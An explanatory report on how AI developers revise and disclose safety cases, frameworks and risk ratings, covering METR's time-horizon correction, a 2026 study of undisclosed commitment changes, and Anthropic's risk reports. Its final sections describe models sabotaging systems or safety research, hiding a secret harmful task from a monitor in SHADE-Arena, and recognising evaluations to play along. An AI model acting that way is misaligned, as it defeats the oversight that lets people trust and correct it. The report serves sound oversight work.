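# How AI developers disclose changed assumptions when they revise safety cases and risk estimates

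## Safety cases, risk estimates and the kinds of change they undergo

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish several kinds of document about the dangers of those models. In some, they commit to testing for certain abilities and to taking specified steps if a model has them. In others, they report test results, estimate the risk, or argue that a particular model is safe enough to release. The dangers are mostly catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyber-attack. There is no long record of such events from which to calculate their probability, so the estimates rely heavily on assumptions.

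Developers also revise these documents often. A new version may give a different risk rating, or the same rating for different reasons. The developer may have run new tests, changed an assumption it cannot test, moved the threshold for acceptable risk, or corrected a calculation error. Announcements can describe these very different changes in the same words, leaving readers to work out which one occurred.

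### The documents and where their assumptions sit

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted twelve developers that published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A framework works mainly through thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the developer must take a stated step, such as tightening security before release.

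A system card is published with a particular model and records that model's test results and safeguards at release. A risk report is a developer's periodic published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. It contains a risk estimate, a statement of how likely or how large a harm is, given as a number or only as a rating such as "very low".

A safety case, the most demanding of these documents, is a structured argument, backed by evidence and resting on stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective might be to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people below one in ten million. The developer has to persuade reviewers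 that the system meets the objective, and until then they treat it as unsafe. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to rely in early cases on an "inability" argument, that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm even if someone tries to use it to do so.

These documents depend on one another. The developer sets a threshold in the framework, reports in the system card that the model scored below it, and concludes in the risk report or safety case that the risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough. If the developer later raises a threshold, "below the threshold" means something different in every later system card, even if the tests and scores are identical.

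An assumption is a claim that an estimate or argument relies on but does not itself establish. Buhl and colleagues place a safety case's assumptions in its scope, next to the conditions that would require a new case. In a framework, the main assumption is implicit in the threshold, namely that models below it cannot cause the harm in question. A system card depends on assumptions about testing, for instance that the testers elicited all of the model's capabilities. In a risk report, the reader sees the rating first and may have to search for the assumptions behind it.

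*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a hypothetical developer's assumptions as numbered claims. One is that the red team (people whom the developer pays to defeat its safeguards) is more competent on average than the novices who might misuse the model. Another is that the model behaves in the evaluation as it will in use. The paper also labels one figure, the month that the developer allows itself to respond to rising risk, as an arbitrary placeholder. A list like this would spare readers of a revised safety case much of the work of finding its assumptions, and they could pick out a specific claim and ask whether it has changed.

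### Five kinds of revision

The simplest kind of revision adds new evidence without changing the assumptions. For example, a developer runs last year's virology test on a new model, the model scores higher, and the developer raises its risk estimate. A reader who trusted the earlier reasoning has no new reason to doubt it.

An assumption can change while the evidence stays the same. For example, a developer might first assume that only untrained people would seek a model's help with a weapon, and later assume that some trained biologists would too. The risk estimate then goes up because the developer has changed its beliefs about the world outside the tests.

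Results from before and after a change of method or threshold are not directly comparable. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, changed its main set of test tasks in January 2026, enlarging it from 170 to 228 and more than doubling the number that take a person eight hours or longer. A new threshold can change the verdict on a model even if the model itself has not changed.

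Correcting an error is a different kind of change, because the old figure was wrong even under its original assumptions. For example, someone may have added where they should have multiplied. The organisation usually issues a restatement, which means it recalculates the earlier figure and publishes it again. The last kind is editorial changes, such as renumbering sections and fixing spelling, which do not alter any obligations or conclusions.

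These categories, such as editorial and material changes, are harder to tell apart than this suggests. A material change is one that could alter what a developer must do or what a reader should conclude. Zhu applies a narrower test to single commitments and calls a change material if it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, the scope of disclosure or the consequence. Under that test, changing "will" to "may" is material, even if it looks like copy-editing. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is also material, but dropping one that follows "for example" is not. The rule is sensible, but dropping an example would still matter to a reader who had taken it as the company's working standard.

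Changes in evidence and changes in assumptions also overlap. If a red team breaks a safeguard in an afternoon, the AI developer has a new test result and learns that its assumption about the safeguard was false. Sometimes evidence shows that a method no longer works. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its trial of whether AI speeds up software developers had become unreliable, partly because some of them declined to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to speed the work up. An assumption that proves false might have been a reasonable guess or a blunder, depending on what the AI developer could have known at the time. Usually only the AI developer knows this, and it is more comfortable to report a refined methodology than to admit a mistake.

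Labelling the kind of change still matters because it determines what the reader should do next. If there is new evidence, the reader needs to check the tests. If an assumption has changed, the reader needs to examine the grounds for it. If the method has changed, the old figure needs to be recalculated on the new basis before anyone compares the two. If there was an error, someone should find out which decisions relied on the wrong number. Accounting standards separate changes of estimate, changes of policy and corrections of errors for much the same reason. A redline, the marked-up copy that shows every textual difference between two versions, does not supply the label, since it marks a moved comma and a changed threshold in the same way. Readers have to get the label from the revision account, the developer's own published statement of what changed, and by Zhu's strict count 64% of material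 changes are not identified there.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a developer expects 100 attempts a year to misuse its model for a certain kind of attack. It estimates a 0.01 chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help and a 0.10 chance that its safeguards miss the attempt.

100 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1 expected harms a year, or one a decade.

A year later the developer has a stronger model. Tests show that the model's help now gives an attempt a 0.02 chance of success. The developer has also installed a new filter and assumes, without testing it against determined attackers, that its safeguards will now miss only 0.05 of attempts. The total is again 0.1, and the developer accurately announces that its risk estimate has not changed. A reconciliation, a table that splits the change between an old estimate and a new one by cause, gives the reader much more information.

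| Step | Calculation | Expected harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Old estimate | 100 × 0.01 × 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model gives more help (new evidence) | 100 × (0.02 − 0.01) × 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Safeguards miss fewer attempts (changed assumption) | 100 × 0.02 × (0.05 − 0.10) | −0.10 |
| New estimate | 100 × 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.10 |

If the assumption about the filter is false and the safeguards still miss one attempt in ten, the total is 100 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2, or one harm every five years. The risk would then have doubled, and the headline estimate omits this increase only because it relies on an assumption nobody has tested.

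The size of each step depends on the order of the steps. If the developer had entered the filter first, the table would show −0.05 and then +0.05, with the same totals at top and bottom. Both versions are correct, so the developer has to say which order it used.

The table omits two further assumptions because they are the same in both versions. The first is that there are 100 attempts, though a more helpful model might well attract more attackers. The second is that attempts that get past the safeguards are no more likely to succeed than the rest, which is why the two probabilities can be multiplied. Skilled attackers are probably better both at getting past the safeguards and at carrying out the attack, in which case the true figure is higher than 0.1 in both years. Clymer and colleagues build a similar but more detailed model, with curves for how much time attackers would need and how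 much they would be willing to spend. They estimate the harm with and without the AI assistant and take the difference.

### METR's corrected time horizons

METR's correction of March 2026 is a real case that a reader can follow down to the algebra. For each leading model METR publishes a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, at which the model succeeds half the time. Each model attempts about 230 tasks several times over, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

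$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to pick the *h* and β that made the observed results most likely. METR (2026) explained in a note of 20 March that its code also subtracted a penalty that grew with β². Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularisation, to keep fitted values from becoming extreme, but in this case it made every curve slightly too flat.

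Flattening the curve raises the 50% horizon for strong models and lowers it for weak ones. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so the data constrain the upper part of its curve, and a flatter curve through that part falls to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so its 50% point moves towards shorter ones. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. If *h* is unchanged, the 80% horizon shrinks as β shrinks.

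On 3 March METR made the penalty negligible and recalculated *h* and β, and therefore both horizons, for the models in its series. The tasks and the models' results did not change. The 50% figures for recent models fell by up to 20%. Earlier models' 50% figures changed less, though their 80% figures changed more.

METR disclosed the correction in stages. The dated log on its web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has a one-line entry for 3 March reporting that METR had corrected a regularisation mistake that affected its measurements. The entry doesn't give the size or direction of the changes. METR gave both in the note 17 days later, with a comparison of old and new values for every model. METR had given January's larger task set a new version number, 1.1, and kept the old series beside it. It did not give the March correction a new number, so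 a figure copied in February can have the same version label as a different figure copied in April.

In the same note, METR tested other reasonable choices, some of which changed its estimates more than the mistake did. Whether a change corrects an error therefore doesn't indicate how large it is. Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model with the longest horizon at the time, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Counting only METR's private tasks lowers that to 7 hours 11 minutes, a 40% reduction. Using other plausible curves lowers recent models' 50% figures by up to 35%. METR calls none of these changes a correction, and most of the resulting estimates stay within its confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction.

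The distinction between correcting a mistake and changing a method is also less clear here than the word "mistake" implies. METR found little reason to pull the slopes towards zero, but thought that pulling them towards their average could make sense, and a version with one common slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. METR could have called the March change a refinement, but by calling it a mistake, it made clear that anyone who had used the old numbers should replace them.

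### Keeping a safety case up to date

METR was revising a measurement. A safety case contains many measurements, along with claims that nobody can measure, and safety engineers have long held that its owner must maintain it for as long as the system runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI researchers for adopting the term "safety case" without this practice of maintenance. It says that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment and justify a finished model after the fact. It points to two old failings in safety engineering: "shelf-ware", a safety case that nobody uses after approval, and "paper safety", a case that rubber-stamps a decision.

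The complaint applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues. They want developers to update a safety case at regular intervals, or when an event such as a new jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards) triggers a review. If the case relies on the model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should track the actual rate after release. They also sketch a buffer, in which the developer allows in advance for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and writes a new case once actual improvement has used up that margin. But they leave the details of when and how to update to further research.

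*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on self-driving vehicles, treats data from the road as the main reason to revise a safety case, with new laws, standards and incidents as others. It argues that a deployed vehicle should always have a valid safety argument. A related approach is the "dynamic" safety case, which engineers link to live measurements so that they can update its claims as the system changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) outline one in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, in which the developer claims that a system remains acceptably safe after a given update. The developer supports this claim with a change-control procedure, a comparison with the previous version and running indicators that must stay within preset limits. The developer also dates each piece of evidence so that a reviewer can trace it back to earlier versions.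 Kelly (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, proposes a way to adjust confidence in a safety argument while the system is running.

Keeping a safety case up to date has considerable practical limits. A dashboard can track a refusal rate, but not whether the red team is still more skilled than the attackers. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that AI systems may change too fast for people to maintain the argument by hand, and that AI tools may select or summarise the evidence. Lee and colleagues note that a business building on another company's model may not learn that the model has changed. Their comparison with the previous version can also miss a series of small losses that add up, because each can pass as statistical noise. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) points to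 a need for modular arguments and for precise impact analysis, which identifies exactly which claims a change affects.

Putting numbers on confidence is also hard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-part fragment of a cyber-misuse argument in which every part must hold. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each part. By the same arithmetic, if confidence in one part falls to 90% and the other six don't change, confidence in the whole falls to about 86%. One doubtful assumption can therefore leave a case short of the confidence it needs, and Barrett and colleagues expect high confidence to be even harder to reach for a full argument.

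There is little evidence that dynamic safety cases would work for frontier models. Lee and colleagues tried their approach on a system that helps score government tenders, but they did not use their pattern for continuous updates. Clymer and colleagues' example involves a hypothetical developer. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that even ordinary safety cases are effective, although most practitioners believe they are.

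None of this makes frequent revision suspect. Clymer and colleagues have their developer update its models and filters every 24 hours as new jailbreaks turn up, and a developer that never revised its estimates would worry a regulator more than one that revised them monthly. Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold details. A chart of how many hours it takes to get past each safeguard would help attackers. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to contain proprietary and sensitive material, and suggest that outsiders might receive redacted versions. But these reasons justify withholding less than a developer might like. In the invented example, the company could keep the filter's design secret, and perhaps the miss rate too, and still disclose that the total held steady only because it assumed the filter would work, which would help an attacker very little.

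## A 2026 study of undisclosed change in safety frameworks

Developers can have good reasons to revise often and to withhold details, so it matters how fully they explain what they changed. In September 2026 Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure this for safety frameworks. Zhu listed every commitment that changed in a revision, then looked for each change in the developer's own account of that revision. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhu presents it as the first systematic measurement of its kind.

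The study covers the twelve developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Zhu collected every public version of their frameworks and anything the developers published to explain those versions. That came to 43 files: 31 labelled versions, three Korean-language texts from the South Korean company Naver, and nine files that a developer had replaced with different text under the same version label. The nine labelled versions of Anthropic's policy match the separate index in METR's *Published company policies*.

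Five of the twelve developers have published only one version of their safety framework. The other seven account for 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Anthropic published redlines for five of these revisions. Six others came with an itemised list of changes, four with a narrative such as a blog post, and four, all xAI's, with no explanation. Zhu traced twelve of the pairs in full, xAI's four and eight that came with a list or a narrative. The main rates are based on those eight.

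### Counting changes

Zhu counts individual commitments, defined as any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however loosely. Zhu ranks their wording from strongest to weakest, starting with "must", "will" and plain present-tense description, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could", and finally recommendations. Zhu classifies each commitment in the older text as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Commitments that appear only in the newer text count as additions. The twelve pairs contain 710 commitments in total.

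The six-part test for a material change covers different kinds of edits. Google DeepMind changed "will" to "may" in its commitment to update its safety cases, and dropped the figure "2x" from its threshold for accelerated AI research. xAI stopped promising that outside red teams would test its safeguards, which is a change of actor. Meta changed a consequence when it replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" for models it rates as high-risk.

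For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change is *announced*, as Meta's change was in its change log. A change is *partially announced* if the developer mentioned the commitment, or a class of commitments specific enough to locate it, without giving the direction or the substance of the change. Microsoft, for instance, used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so every twelve, which it described as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A change is *silent* if nothing in the developer's account points to it. OpenAI downgraded a commitment to enable outside research and government access, and none of the twelve items in its change log covers this.

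The partially announced changes can go on either side of the line, so there are two rates:

$$\text{strict} = \frac{\text{silent} + \text{partially announced}}{\text{material changes}} \qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{\text{silent}}{\text{material changes}}$$

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework made 42 material changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 were partially announced and 10 were silent. The strict rate of undisclosed change, which includes partially announced changes because they were only mentioned, is (10 + 14) / 42 = 0.57. The lenient rate, which includes only silent changes, is 10 / 42 = 0.24.

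### How much developers announced

Across the eight pairs, developers announced 140 of 392 material changes, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The rate of undisclosed change is therefore 64% (95% confidence interval 59 to 69) on the strict measure, which counts partially announced changes as undisclosed, and 30% (26 to 35) on the lenient measure, which does not. In the table, "weakened" includes removed and relocated commitments.

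| Revision | Date of later version | Account | Material changes | Weakened / strengthened / added | Announced / partial / silent | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Oct 2024 | itemised | 79 | 47 / 10 / 22 | 35 / 32 / 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Feb 2026 | narrative | 86 | 56 / 4 / 26 | 28 / 31 / 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Apr 2025 | itemised | 42 | 30 / 2 / 10 | 18 / 14 / 10 | 57% | 24% |
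| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Sep 2025 | narrative | 32 | 17 / 7 / 8 | 8 / 11 / 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Apr 2026 | itemised | 27 | 6 / 10 / 11 | 14 / 10 / 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Apr 2026 | itemised | 81 | 11 / 13 / 57 | 27 / 20 / 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | Feb 2026 | itemised | 21 | 9 / 4 / 8 | 3 / 5 / 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Jul 2026 | narrative | 24 | 11 / 4 / 9 | 7 / 11 / 6 | 71% | 25% |
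| xAI first to second draft | Feb 2025 | none | 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | – | – | – |
| xAI draft to first final version | Aug 2025 | none | 34 | 17 / 10 / 7 | – | – | – |
| xAI Aug to Dec 2025 | Dec 2025 | none | 9 | 1 / 3 / 5 | – | – | – |
| xAI Dec 2025 to Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 | none | 44 | 24 / 10 / 10 | – | – | – |

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Their formula treats the 392 changes as independent, but one team usually writes a single account of a whole revision, so the changes within a pair tend to be disclosed or left undisclosed together. The strict rate for single revisions ranges from 48% to 86%.

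The rate also depends on the unit of counting. If a developer loosens a paragraph containing three promises and mentions the paragraph vaguely in one line, that is three unidentified changes when counted by promise but one when counted by paragraph. Zhu regrouped the changes by section of the framework, which gives 170 units. At this level the strict rate is 49% (42 to 57) and the lenient rate is 20% (15 to 27). These figures favor developers, because one announced change makes a whole section count as announced. If a section instead counts as silent when more than half of its changes are silent, the strict rate is 58%.

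Changes to thresholds and triggers matter most to anyone trying to follow a risk estimate. Developers said nothing at all about only 18% of the 60 changes in this category, the lowest share of the nine categories. But the strict rate is 60%, because developers usually mentioned that something about their thresholds had changed but more often than not didn't say what. Zhu draws no conclusions from differences between categories, some of which are very small.

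Itemised accounts do somewhat better than narrative ones such as blog posts, with a strict rate of 61% compared with 70%, but this difference could easily be chance. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight pairs "narrative", 13% produce a gap at least as large. Longer accounts don't seem to do better either. Anthropic's 14,274-word account of version 3.0 has a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 has a rate of 48%.

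Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items in an account. Revisions with more items had lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58. That is suggestive, but with eight pairs the correlation would have to be at least about 0.74 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. It also shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes, which seems a fairer comparison because larger revisions need more items to cover them.

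California's frontier AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework. The strict rate was 60% (92 of 153 changes) across the three revisions before that date and 67% (160 of 239) across the five after it. The lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%. Zhu makes no causal claim, and the comparison can't support one because it is mostly between different companies. Only two developers have revisions in the study from both before and after the date. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

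### Weakened commitments

Across all twelve pairs, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75% (70 to 80). (Two of the paper's tables differ by one row, which does not affect the percentage.) The 230 include commitments that became weaker in one respect and stronger in another, which the paper codes as weakened. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. Developers also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision alone, so the 75% figure does not mean that the frameworks as a whole became about three-quarters weaker.

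The study found that developers were more often silent about weakenings than strengthenings, but only on the strict reading, which counts a change as silent unless it was announced in full. On that reading, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) were silent, against 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54), so the odds of silence were about twice as high for a weakening (odds ratio 2.12, p = 0.022). On the lenient reading, which counts only changes left completely silent, the figures were 33% and 30% (odds ratio 1.15, p = 0.74). Developers therefore pointed to both kinds of change about equally often, but they gave the direction more often for strengthenings, announcing 48% of them in full compared with 30% of weakenings.

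The strict gap is also less certain than its p-value implies. The test treats changes as independent, an assumption Zhu rejects when comparing lists with narratives because it overstates precision. Zhu adds that the gap has the same sign in seven of the eight pairs, though in four of the seven it is based on two to four strengthenings, and for Anthropic's version 3.0 it is two points. Much of the gap comes from Google DeepMind, which announced none of its 23 weakenings in full but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without its two revisions, the strict rates are 65% for weakenings (107 of 164) and 59% for strengthenings (22 of 37), and the gap falls from eighteen points to six.

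Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger. In a specialised organisation, nobody sees all the small departures from the rules together, so their total can go unreported without anyone concealing it. Under this explanation, the people who write a change log know the themes of the revision and describe those, but miss the individual commitments that changed. The large share of partially announced changes fits this explanation well. But structural secrecy predicts only that disclosure will be patchy, which most other explanations would predict too.

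The second explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation maintains a formal structure for outsiders to see while its real activity follows a different course. A company doing this would advertise what it adds and not mention what it loosens, so decoupling predicts the gap between weakenings and strengthenings on the strict reading, and structural secrecy doesn't. This support is weak because much of the gap depends on Google DeepMind and on partial announcements. Decoupling also fits poorly with the additions, since a company would most want to publicise new commitments, yet 62% of them are silent on the strict reading. Zhu does not infer intent, and notes that the people who write change logs may simply be advocates of the new parts. Telling the explanations apart would take evidence from inside the companies about who wrote the accounts and what they knew.

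### Reliability of the coding

Zhu first coded the 710 commitments with help from a Claude model, using a written codebook, and then reviewed 244 of them individually. Three fresh runs of the same model agreed poorly with the reviewed codes on whether changes were announced, so Zhu re-examined the 249 disputed commitments, had new copies of the model code them again without seeing the earlier answers, and settled the remaining differences. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because dozens of changes first coded as silent were recoded as partially announced. The size of that drop makes the lenient rate considerably less certain than its interval of 26% to 35% implies.

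As a last check, two other Claude models each coded a sample of fifty commitments. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement with Zhu's codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.94 and 1.00 for the two models on whether a change was material, and 0.92 on its direction. It was only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the change was announced, partially announced or silent, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced. Both the strict rate and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depend on that distinction.

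The effect on the strict rate was modest. On the same sample, the rate was 58% with Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% with the two models' codes. Agreement was higher, at 94%, on whether a change was silent, which is the only judgment the lenient rate requires.

Zhu is the only person who has coded the data by hand, and Zhu also wrote the codebook and had a hypothesis to test. Models from one family that follow the same codebook may well make the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that the rules are consistent than that they are right. The models are also Anthropic's, and 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic's rates are unremarkable, which is mildly reassuring, but an independent human coder would be a better safeguard. Zhu has published the sample with instructions for coding it, and has promised to correct any code that a developer shows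 to be wrong. No reply or replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026, a few weeks after the paper came out.

### Changes outside the rate

xAI's 88 material changes do not enter the rates, because there is no account to compare them with. This has the odd result that a company can avoid a bad score by explaining nothing. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

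The rates also exclude the nine replaced files, even though a change made under the same version label is among the hardest to notice. Most of the differences are trivial, such as a corrected surname. Zhu judged two to be material, both in a file that Meta replaced in March 2025. The new wording changed which models the framework covers and what would stop Meta from releasing one.

Anthropic's five redlined revisions automatically score zero for undisclosed change, since a redline shows every change. Zhu concedes that this is partly circular, and tested it by tracing one of the five, version 3.0 to 3.1. That revision has 61 commitments and five material changes, and the redline marks all five changes. On the strict reading, a reader who relied only on Anthropic's prose summaries would have missed two of them. Even with the redline, the reader has to work out the direction of those two changes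 by comparing the wording, because Anthropic nowhere states it. In other kinds of account, a change whose direction isn't stated usually counts as only partially announced. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier case of the same gap between redline and summary. Anthropic had dropped a promise that it would define its next tier of safeguards by the time it reached the tier below. It discussed the removal in a linked redline but did not flag it in the main version history.

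Zhu's study counts every material change once, regardless of importance. When Anthropic published version 3.0, it explained at length why it was giving up its commitment to pause development unilaterally. That was probably the change that mattered most to readers, yet Anthropic's strict rate for the revision is 67%. The rate therefore measures how completely a developer accounts for its changes, and a developer with a high rate may have been quite open about the most important one. The study also has no comparison group, so nobody can say yet whether two-thirds is unusual for a corporate or regulatory standard of this length.

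The study's largest gap for this report is that it covers only frameworks. Zhu excluded system cards because each describes a single model at one point in time, and did not examine how developers explain a changed risk rating. A developer could list every edit to its framework and still raise or lower a risk estimate without mentioning the assumption behind the change.

### Other attempts to track revisions

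Zhu builds on Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Their team at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones, so changing "will" to "may" lowers the score.

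xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while this work was under way, and Stelling and colleagues set out what had become weaker in each and which scores fell as a result. They are careful about what follows from this. A company might simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice, or might have learned that a commitment was badly designed. Their complaint is that without a change log and reasons, outsiders can't tell such cases from a real retreat. Because they list only weakenings, though, their account of the two revisions is one-sided. Zhu counts 34 weakenings in the same two revisions, but also 17 strengthenings and 15 additions. Nor are the two studies fully independent, since Zhu took some of the examples that anchored the coding from SaferAI's list.

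They also seem to disagree about Anthropic's version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues cite it as proof that a developer can revise openly, because Anthropic published extensive reasoning for dropping its pause commitment. Zhu finds that Anthropic did not announce 58 of the 86 material changes in that revision. Both descriptions are accurate, because a company can explain its main change well without listing the others. Zhu proposes requiring developers by law to list every material change and its direction.

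The AI Policy Watchtower, run by a non-profit called The Midas Project, keeps a running log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and of cases where a company appears to have broken its own policy. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several of these for The Midas Project and sorts them into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. In one case, xAI adopted a limit on how often a model may lie in a standard test and a week later released a model that exceeded it, arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Even a complete log of policy edits would not have revealed this, because the policy's text had not changed.

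Gallagher sees a consistent pattern of companies breaking commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The examples are worrying, but The Midas Project selected them, and Gallagher gives no count of the times a company kept its word against its own interests.

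## Anthropic's risk reports from 2025 to 2026

Zhu's study left out risk ratings, but Anthropic has published enough of them to compare. From October 2025 to August 2026, it issued five documents that rate the catastrophic risk from its models in words rather than numbers. As of early October 2026, Anthropic's log of its policy and reports listed no later risk report.

| Date | Document and main model | Rating | Anthropic's main reasons |
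|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Pilot sabotage report, Claude Opus 4 | Sabotage: very low, but not completely negligible | Limited capabilities, no consistent dangerous goals, similarity to earlier models, some monitoring |
| 10 Feb 2026 | Sabotage report, Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage: very low but not negligible | No sign of dangerous goals, little ability to hide them, safeguards against the remaining risk |
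| Feb 2026 | First full Risk Report, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage: very low but not negligible | As in the sabotage report |
| | | Automated research: very low | Model far from able to automate research fully |
| | | Known chemical and biological weapons: very low but not negligible | Classifiers and other safeguards |
| | | Novel chemical and biological weapons: low, with substantial uncertainty | Model not yet able to help well-resourced groups |
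| 7 Apr 2026 | Alignment update, Claude Mythos Preview | Misalignment: very low, but higher than for previous models | Model more capable and used more autonomously, though better aligned and better monitored |
| 14 Aug 2026 | Second Risk Report, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Misalignment: low | Incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| | | Automated research: low | Threshold not met, but less confidence because tests have saturated |
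| | | Known chemical and biological weapons: low, and February's rating changed to low | Eleven-month gap in the classifiers |

The August report covers events up to 15 July, so it does not rate Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released later. Its ratings in three categories are one step above February's, each for a different reason. For misalignment, Anthropic added caution after a run of security incidents. For known weapons, it found that a fact it had relied on was false. For automated research, its best tests had stopped registering progress, and it isn't clear that Anthropic meant to raise the rating.

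### What happened to the argument about misalignment

Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by skewing the results of safety research. From April 2026 it called this category "misalignment". In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex work, could not reliably hide what it was doing, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It also relied on the model's similarity to earlier ones and on monitoring that it called incomplete. It warned that substantially weakening any one of these supports could greatly increase the risk. Readers can therefore check the later reports by looking at how each support has changed.

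The pilot report's first argument was that Opus 4 was unreliable. The model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, and occasionally got two-digit arithmetic wrong, so Anthropic would probably notice its mistakes if it tried to carry out a long sabotage plan. Four months later, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 described the new model as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a human specialist hours. In April, Anthropic wrote "hours or days". The August report's eight main claims don't include unreliability, although Anthropic still argues later in the report that its models can't yet get enough steps right in a row to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic was open about the growth in capability, but the risk rating hardly changed between October and February, so a reader who compared only the ratings would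 have missed that one of the arguments behind them had weakened.

Anthropic still makes the claim about hiding, but in a softer form. Part of the evidence in 2025 came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model receives an ordinary task and a secret harmful one and has to complete both without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before it acted, it could not keep the secret task out of its reasoning, though Anthropic cautioned that better prompting might have brought out more skill. The August version is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Far more now depends on this claim, because much of Anthropic's other evidence is that it has seen no sign of severe misalignment, which is reassuring only if its models couldn't conceal the signs. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes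 that Anthropic admits it may be wrong about covert capabilities and that many other claims would then fail. He agrees that the claim is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence comes largely from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise and play along with. The objection seems right to me in principle, but it would apply to almost any behavioural test.

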